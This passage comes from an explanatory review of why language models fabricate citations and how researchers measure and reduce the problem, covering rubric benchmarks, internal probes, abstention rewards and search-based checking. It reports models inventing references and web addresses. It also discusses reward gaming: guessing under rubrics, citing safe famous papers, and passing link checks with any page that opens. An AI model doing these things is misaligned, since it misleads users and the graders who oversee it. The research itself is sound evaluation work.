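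A two-way verdict also does not show what is wrong with a reference. *Source or It Didn't Happen* (2026) therefore records which field is false in each of 2,450 constructed references. It also includes 957 references from conference submissions, 807 of them from 647 papers that the ICLR 2026 organisers rejected for fabricated references. A grader that can tell a wrong identifier from an invented title can deduct less for the wrong identifier, which is usually the less serious error.

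Even after a grader finds the cited paper, the paper may not support the claim. The graders in *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) get the text of the cited source and judge whether it supports the statement. They can then read the source instead of relying on memory, which suits a language model much better. Even so, *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites evidence that graders accept claims the cited passage does not justify.

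### What rubrics ask for

A rubric could tell the grader to do all of this, but many rubrics reward the presence of sources without providing a way to check them. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ResearchRubrics*, had people with a strong scientific or technical background write 2,593 criteria for 101 research requests. Each criterion has a weight from −5 to 5. The grader decides whether an answer satisfies it fully (1), partly (0.5) or not at all (0), and the score is:

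score = sum of (weight × verdict) ÷ sum of the positive weights

One of the six categories, "Use of References", checks whether references "are specific, relevant, and actually support claims". But the grader is given only the request, the answer and the criterion, so it can assess whether a reference is specific and looks relevant but can't verify that the paper exists or supports the claim. A convincing fabricated reference could therefore receive full credit.

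Negative weights in a rubric penalise faults that its writer expected, such as a particular factual error. Nobody can predict the title of a paper that a model will invent. A general criterion against fabricated references would cover every case, but the grader would need a search tool to apply it.

None of the six categories is for admitting ignorance. An answer of "I don't know" satisfies no positive criterion and triggers no negative one, so it normally scores zero. A guess scores more if it happens to satisfy a positive criterion, and loses points only if a negative criterion covers the mistake. A rubric like this rewards guessing much as binary scoring does, unless its author adds suitable negative criteria.

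A research agent can give more faulty citations than another and still score higher. Sharma and colleagues report that Google's research agent, which searches the web, gave 111 citations, of which 81% were accurate, while Perplexity's gave 31, of which 90% were accurate. Google's agent therefore gave about 21 faulty citations and Perplexity's about three, but Google's scored 67.7% on the rubrics and Perplexity's 56.6%. Many of the criteria have nothing to do with citations, so the extra citations may not be the reason for the higher score.

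Other benchmarks deal with sources and gaps differently:

- ResearchQA has 21,400 questions with an average of about 7.5 criteria each, according to *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Some of the criteria concern citations.
- DeepResearch Bench, which the same paper describes, has a measure called FACT that checks whether each cited source supports its claim. It reports both the accuracy of the citations and the number of useful ones, so a system can't do well on both by citing only one safe source. But an invented finding with no citation escapes the check.
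- *DEER* (2025) includes the criterion "Specification of scope/limitations". This rewards a report for stating its limits, which isn't the same as rewarding a model for leaving a question unanswered.
- *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) has a model review rubrics for training. Its instructions list uncertainty among the things that good research should address, but treat negative weights as "problematic unless explicitly justified". Without negative weights, a false statement costs nothing beyond the points that a true one would have earned.

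The model grader in HealthBench, OpenAI's rubric-based test of health answers, agreed with human judgement at 0.709 on a scale where 1 is perfect, according to Sharma and colleagues. Their own graders reached 0.72 to 0.76 when they had to choose between "satisfied" and "not satisfied". This agreement shows that a model applies criteria much as people do, but it doesn't show that the model or the people looked for the cited trial. An average score can also hide a bad answer that a patient or doctor who asks once could receive. HealthBench scores fell by a third when the worst of 16 answers to each question counted instead of the average.

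The wording of criteria also affects how closely a language model's grades match those of human graders. Agreement rose by about three points when Sharma and colleagues added short examples to each criterion, but fell by 15 to 20 points when a language model expanded the criteria. Developers who generate rubrics automatically may therefore get scores that differ from those experts would give.

### A worked example

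Suppose a user asks how many people took part in the 2019 trial of velotrine, the made-up drug from earlier, and how much sooner those who took the drug fell asleep. The right answers are 108 people and 22 minutes. Penalised scoring here deducts one point for a wrong answer. Under both binary and penalised scoring, the grader has the right figures but doesn't check references.

- **Rubric A** gives two points for stating a number of participants, two for stating a time and two for citing a specific study. The grader sees only the question and the answer.
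- **Rubric B** gives two points for each correct figure, deducts two for each wrong one and gives one for each figure that the answer admits it doesn't know. It adds two points for a reference that exists and reports the figures, and deducts four for one that doesn't exist. The grader has the trial report and can look up references.

| Answer | Binary | Penalised | Rubric A | Rubric B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
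| Confident, both figures wrong, fabricated reference | 0 | −1 | 6 | −8 |
| Confident, both figures right, fabricated reference | 1 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| Both figures right, no source | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 22 minutes, admits not knowing the number of participants, no source | Not determined | Not determined | 2 | 3 |

Binary and penalised scoring have no score for the last answer, because their rules cover only correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions. AA-Omniscience has a "partly correct" label for such answers, which neither adds to the net score nor reduces it.

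Rubric A ranks the worst answer joint first because it rewards filling every gap with something. Binary and penalised scoring detect the wrong figures but not the fabricated reference. Only Rubric B separates all four answers, provided the lookup works.

An answer that has both figures right and cites the real trial report should score six under Rubric B. If the grader wrongly decides that the report doesn't exist, the answer loses two points and a further four, and scores zero. Leaving out the reference guarantees four points, so citing a real source raises the expected score only if the grader wrongly rejects fewer than a third of real sources. At the wrongful rejection rates for the collected references in *CiteAudit*, the expected score for citing the report would be 5.7 with the lookup system, 5.1 with Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 with GPT-5.2. A model trained on GPT-5.2's scores would learn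 to leave out its real sources.

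## Trials of remedies: internal signals, training to decline, and search

Trials of remedies for invented references also test explanations of what causes them. If models guess because of how they are scored, for instance, rewarding them differently should make them guess less. If a model's internal signals differ when a reference is false, the model contains information that its answers don't reflect.

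### Detecting false details from inside the model

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer represents the token as a list of numbers called a hidden state. A *linear probe* is a classifier that multiplies each of these numbers by a weight and adds up the results. Chen and colleagues trained probes to tell false details from correct ones in references that Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba, had generated from memory. They trained a separate probe for each kind of detail at each of the model's 64 layers, and tested each probe on topics it had not been trained on.

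They measured success by the *AUC* (area under the curve), the chance that the probe scores a random false detail higher than a random correct one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. The probes scored between 0.81 and 0.92 on the kind of detail they were trained on, but between 0.46 and 0.59 on any other kind. A probe trained on titles, for example, was almost useless for authors.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the model represents errors in each kind of detail separately. But a probe will pick up anything that tends to accompany errors. If most of the wrong years are recent, for example, a probe can do well from the year alone. Two results suggest the probes may rely on such cues. The probe for years worked best at layer 2, where the model has barely processed the text, and got worse after that. The probe for authors never fell below 0.89 in the early layers and gained only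 about four points by its best layer, the 46th. Chen and colleagues don't report results for a classifier given only the text, which would show how much of the signal comes from these superficial cues. They did repeat the transfer test on Mistral Small, where probes worked noticeably better across different details, so the separation is partly specific to one model.

The team also used the probes to read the hidden states of finished references, which it had fed back into the model with a label around each detail. The results show that the model processes a false name differently from a true one once the name is in the text, but not whether that difference existed before the model chose the name.

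### Switching neurons off

To test for a cause, Chen and colleagues looked for individual neurons to change. The part of Qwen2.5-32B they studied has 27,648 neurons in each layer, about 1.77 million in all. They measured how much each neuron contributed to its layer's output and kept those that reliably contributed more when a detail was false. This left 224 neurons for titles, 129 for years, 78 for authors, 51 for venues and 30 for DOIs. They then had the model write new references while multiplying the activity of one of these groups by four or setting it to zero. As a control, they set an equal number of random neurons to zero.

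| Detail | Correct, no change | Its neurons amplified fourfold | Its neurons off | Random neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 76.3% | 4.7% | 82.8% | 59.9% |
| Authors | 17.5% | 8.5% | 23.7% | 15.3% |
| Year | 48.5% | 27.7% | 46.5% | 40.8% |
| Venue | 41.2% | 31.6% | 35.1% | 35.2% |
| DOI | 54.6% | 38.1% | 55.2% | 49.1% |

Amplifying the neurons linked to each detail made that detail less accurate. This may not show that those neurons cause errors, because multiplying any 224 neurons by four might disrupt the model, and the team never amplified random neurons for comparison. Amplifying the title neurons also cut correct author lists to zero and correct DOIs to 2.4%, which suggests general damage. The evidence is stronger for the DOI neurons. Amplifying them made DOIs less accurate but improved the other details by 4 to 11 points, so the model was not generally damaged.

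A remedy would have to switch the neurons off, and doing so brought only small gains. Accuracy rose by about six points each for titles and authors but fell by about as much for venues, and the average change over the five details was one point. The samples were also small. The percentages fit roughly 97 references per condition, so titles improved from about 74 correct out of 97 to 82 out of 99, which could easily be chance.

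The comparison with random neurons looks more impressive, at 22.9 points for titles, but this is mainly because switching off random neurons caused a 16.4-point drop. That is a surprisingly large drop from so few neurons, and someone should check it before relying on the control.

### Asking for the authors three times

Researchers can also look for a similar signal without examining the model's internals. In *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) borrowed an idea from police interviews. Detectives question witnesses separately and ask them to describe what they saw, because witnesses who are making up their account are less likely to agree on details than on a yes-or-no answer. Adam Kalai, a co-author, later co-wrote both theory papers on why models hallucinate.

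They asked each of six models for five titles on each of 200 computer science topics, and labelled a title as invented if a web search for the exact words found nothing. GPT-4 invented 46.8% of its titles by this test. They then checked each title in two ways:

- For the *indirect* check, they asked the model who wrote the paper, in three separate sessions. The same model compared the lists of authors in pairs and estimated how far they overlapped, from 0% to 100%. The score was the average overlap.
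- For the *direct* check, they asked the model whether the paper existed, ten times, and counted the share of replies that said yes.

GPT-4's indirect check had an AUC of 0.878, so a real title had an 88% chance of getting more consistent answers about its authors than an invented one. Asking GPT-4 directly whether the paper existed did about as well, at 0.887. For ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2 model, the indirect check worked better than the direct one. Combining the two gave the best results for every model, but neither check worked well for the smaller Llama models or GPT-3.

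The indirect check fails when an invented title suggests an obvious author. GPT-4 invented a book called *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making*, and in all three sessions it named Hillier and Lieberman, who wrote the real *Introduction to Operations Research*. The check also rejects a real paper when the model produces the right title but cannot name who wrote it. This is likely to be common for obscure papers, since models get author lists wrong more often than any other part of a reference. Like Naser's filter, which keeps the titles that several models or runs agree on, the check would discard many of the papers a specialist most wants.

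Agrawal and colleagues call their method "only partially reliable and impractically expensive" and acknowledge that looking up the title in an index would be more accurate. Checking a title with GPT-4 cost about 7 cents in 2023. The method is more interesting for statements that no index lists, such as research findings.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) developed a version for such statements in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, published in *Nature*. They ask the model the same question several times and group the answers that mean the same thing, using a language model to judge whether each answer implies the other. They then calculate how widely the answers are spread over the groups:

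semantic entropy = −Σ p × ln(p)

Here p is the share of answers, or of probability, in each group. If ten answers all mean the same, the entropy is 0. If seven agree, two share another meaning and one has a third, it is 0.80, and if all ten differ it is 2.30. Grouping by meaning matters because "a third fewer relapses" and "relapses fell by 33%" are the same finding in different words. A high entropy suggests the model is guessing, but a low one doesn't show that the answer is right, because a model that has learned a common mistake will repeat it every time, as GPT-4 did with Hillier and Lieberman.

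### Familiar names

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic researchers Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues identified internal features, or patterns of activity, that affect whether Claude 3.5 Haiku declines to answer. Features for being unable to answer are active by default, and features that respond to familiar names suppress them. The model says that Michael Jordan plays basketball but declines to name a sport for Michael Batkin, a made-up person. When the researchers artificially activated the features for a known answer, the model gave Batkin a sport.

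The researchers also asked the model for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It named a famous paper on image recognition that Karpathy did not write. In their explanation, the familiar name switched off the model's default refusal, although the model couldn't recall a particular paper. This could explain why a model that declines to describe an invented animal may still invent references on a familiar topic. But the traces cover only a few prompts to one model from 2024, and nobody has shown that the same mechanism produces invented titles in general.

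Whether any of these models "knows" that it is inventing depends on what "knows" means. Agrawal and colleagues use the word for a pattern of behaviour in which the model gives consistent authors for real papers and inconsistent ones for invented papers. But the inconsistency appears only when somebody compares separate sessions, and a model writing a reference in one session has no access to the others. The probes show that an outside classifier can extract some information about errors, but not that the model uses it. The features for familiar names come closest to evidence that the model knows, because changing them changed whether it declined. However, they track whether a name is familiar, not whether the answer is true, which is why the model failed on Karpathy.

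Agrawal and colleagues infer that some invention could be prevented by changing how models generate text, without new training data. This is reasonable, because a model's answers to questions about a title it had invented often revealed that the title was false, with no change to the model's parameters. Training may still contribute to the problem, since it determines whether a model acts on such a signal.

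### Rewarding a model for giving up

In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) changed the reward in reinforcement learning. A correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0, and giving up earns an amount c between the two. As with partial credit on a benchmark, answering earns more on average than giving up only when the chance of being right exceeds c.

In practice, ordinary training with this reward often goes wrong. Suppose c is 0.4 and the model initially solves 10% of its problems. Answering earns 0.1 on average and giving up earns 0.4, so the model learns to give up on everything. It then no longer produces successful attempts to learn from. In a maze game, the trained program always gave up when the credit was 0.3 or more, and hardly ever did when it was 0.1. A small Qwen model trained on mathematics with a credit of 0.4 also ended up abstaining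 on every problem.

Arora and colleagues therefore train the model to maximise a different quantity:

(1 − c) × log(chance of success) + c × log(1 − chance of error)

The first term falls without limit as the chance of success approaches zero, so the model can't settle on always giving up. Suppose a model has probability p of solving a problem if it tries, and can't tell its good attempts from its bad ones. The formula is then highest if the model always answers when p is at least c, and otherwise answers with probability (1 − c)/(1 − p). With c at 0.8 and p at 0.1, it should still answer 22% of the time, whereas the plain reward is highest if it never answers. These extra attempts keep the model learning, but they also produce errors.

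They trained a single model on five values of c at once, with a sentence after each problem stating how cautious to be. At the lowest setting it told the model to "always attempt an answer", and at the highest to "avoid guessing". On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the cautious setting cut wrong answers from 79.1% to 8.9% and correct ones by 3.1 percentage points. If the model answered everything at the lowest setting, the results for every 1,000 answers would be as follows:

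| | Told to always attempt | Told to avoid guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 209 | 178 |
| Wrong | 791 | 89 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 733 |

The model mostly gave up on problems it would have got wrong, avoiding 702 wrong answers and losing 31 right ones. The share of its answers that were correct rose from 21% to 67%, still below the 80% that the cautious setting is meant to require. With a credit of 0.8 for giving up, the model averages 0.76 on these problems, less than the 0.80 a program would get by always giving up. The extra attempts built into the formula may partly explain this shortfall, and AIME problems may also be harder than those used in training.

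Caution doesn't always reduce the number of correct answers. A model trained with half credit for surviving without finishing the board won 77.4% of its Minesweeper games and hit a mine in 6.0%, compared with 67.4% and 17.0% for a model trained without this credit.

These experiments are much stronger evidence that rewards cause guessing than a survey of benchmarks can be, because the researchers changed the reward and the behaviour changed with it. In the mathematics experiment, though, the instruction changed along with the reward. Arora and colleagues also trained a separate model with a neutral prompt and no credit for giving up. In its reasoning, that model often expressed doubt and then wrote that it would guess.

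The caution partly carried over to other subjects. On AbstentionBench, the collection of unanswerable questions, the trained model had an F1 score of 0.677 at its most cautious setting and 0.472 with c at 0.2. An ordinary Qwen chatbot of the same size scored 0.590. F1 combines the share of unanswerable questions the model declined with the share of its abstentions that were justified. It can rise simply because a model abstains more, so it isn't clear how much better the trained model became at choosing what to decline.

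Arora and colleagues did not train any model on references. In principle this would be easy, since software could look up each title and score real papers, invented papers and refusals differently. But recalling a title offers fewer clues to an error than solving a mathematical problem, where a model can often check its solution as it works. Some of the trained model's refusals came after it found a contradiction in its reasoning. A model trained on references could also get the reward by citing the same famous papers every time, and it would learn to avoid obscure papers if the lookup wrongly rejected them.

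### Web addresses that never existed

Search addresses ignorance directly by supplying what the model doesn't remember. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Delip Rao, Eric Wong and Chris Callison-Burch tested whether models with search still cite pages that don't exist. They tried to open the web addresses that ten systems had cited in answers to 100 research questions. If an address failed, they looked for it in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. They classed it as a dead link if the archive had a copy, and as invented if it did not.

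Between 3.0% and 13.3% of each system's addresses counted as invented under this test. The systems date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better. Rao and colleagues consider these rates lower bounds, but a real page that the archive never saved also counts as invented, so the true rates could be lower.

| System | Addresses cited | Invented | Dead links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 3.2% | 5.2% |
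| OpenAI deep research | 4,121 | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 8.8% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 11,309 | 13.3% | 5.2% |

GPT-4o and three other OpenAI models cited no pages that had gone offline, so every address that failed was apparently invented. A system that copies addresses from a search index should occasionally copy one that has since gone offline. The absence of such links suggests that the models wrote some addresses from memory even though they could search, but the companies don't disclose enough to confirm this.

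Deep research agents, which search repeatedly before writing a long report, invented 10.7% of their web addresses, compared with 4.8% for the other systems. But this comparison includes only two agents, and Gemini's supplied nearly three quarters of the addresses. OpenAI's agent invented fewer than most of the ordinary search systems. Searching more often therefore doesn't guarantee real addresses, but the result doesn't show that deep research makes invention worse.

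In a second test, on questions from 32 academic fields, the share of web addresses that didn't open varied by subject. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it was 4.0% in mathematics and 17.4% in healthcare and medicine.

Rao and colleagues then gave three models a tool for checking links and let them correct their answers. The share of failed addresses fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Between 10% and 20% of addresses remained unclassified, mostly because of paywalls and sites that block automated access. About 11% of a sample of these were dead, which would add one or two percentage points to each rate. GPT-5 nano, a much smaller model, called the tool but kept proposing addresses that the tool had already flagged. A working link also doesn't show that the page supports the claim, so a model could pass the check by replacing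 an invented address with any page that opens.

### Reference entries with search switched on

Search also leaves many smaller errors in references to real papers. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash the title and first author of 931 papers and asked for a complete reference entry. The models searched the web for 97.4% of them. They got 83.6% of the details right, but only 50.9% of the entries were fully correct.

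Search did change the kind of error. Of all the details, 10.1% were missing and only 1.8% were made up. The models seldom described a completely different paper, although the prompt gave them the title, which made that mistake easier to avoid.

Accuracy was much lower for papers published after training ended than for popular ones, and Rao and Callison-Burch take this as evidence that the models rely heavily on memory even when they search. Another explanation, which their own results support, is that search engines index new papers poorly. GPT-5's training data end in October 2024 and so include neither the 2025 nor the 2026 papers on AI, yet it got 59.7% of the details right for 2025 and 34.6% for 2026. The quality of the search system evidently matters too, since Gemini 3 Flash reached 83.4% on recent papers, compared with 56.9% for GPT-5 and 54.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

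The most effective remedy took a reference's details from a bibliographic database instead of having the model write them. Software fetched the paper's record, and the model used it to revise its first answer. This raised the share of fully correct entries from 50.9% to 78.3% and introduced errors into only 0.8% of the details that had been right. Letting GPT-5 and Claude call the database themselves while searching helped less and introduced errors into 4.8% of the correct details.

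The test favoured the better-performing method in two ways. The software looked up each paper by the address or DOI in the benchmark's own records, whereas the models that called the database had to find the identifier first. The team had also used the same software to compile many of the correct answers. The gain is probably smaller for a researcher who starts with only a title.

### OpenScholar

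Ai2's *Now in Nature* (2026) describes OpenScholar, which researchers at Ai2, a non-profit institute, and the University of Washington built around search. It retrieves passages from 45 million open-access papers and cites them in its answers. A system that cites only what it retrieves can't invent a paper, but it can still cite the wrong one for a claim, and it can't cite papers outside its collection.

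The University of Washington's *In a study, AI model OpenScholar synthesizes scientific research and cites sources* (2026) reports that GPT-4o fabricated 78% to 90% of its citations in the team's tests, while OpenScholar cited sources as accurately as human experts did. Sixteen scientists also compared the AI systems' answers with answers written by experts. They preferred the answers from OpenScholar's own model 51% of the time, and those from GPT-4o 31% of the time when it worked alone and 70% when it ran inside OpenScholar's search system. Because GPT-4o was the underlying model in both cases, this is good evidence that the system improved the answers.

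This preference is weaker evidence that the scientists were rewarding real references. Times Higher Education's *New chatbot ‘outperforms PhDs on literature reviews’* reports that answers from the two versions of OpenScholar averaged 706 and 1,447 words, while the experts' averaged 424. The study attributes the preference mainly to broader and deeper coverage, and GPT-4o's low score to poor coverage. But people tend to prefer longer answers, and a fairer comparison would have given the experts the same number of words. In Nature Asia's summary (2026), the team cautions that systems based on language models can't fully automate the synthesis of scientific literature.

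Language models with search can still invent references when asked for too many. In *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools*, a test on four cardiology topics, no tool invented a reference when asked for up to ten. When the researchers asked for longer lists of clinical studies, ChatGPT-5 invented ten references, or 17%. Nine of these were on a new and broad topic, for which it had been asked for 22 articles. All ten came after the eleventh reference in their lists.
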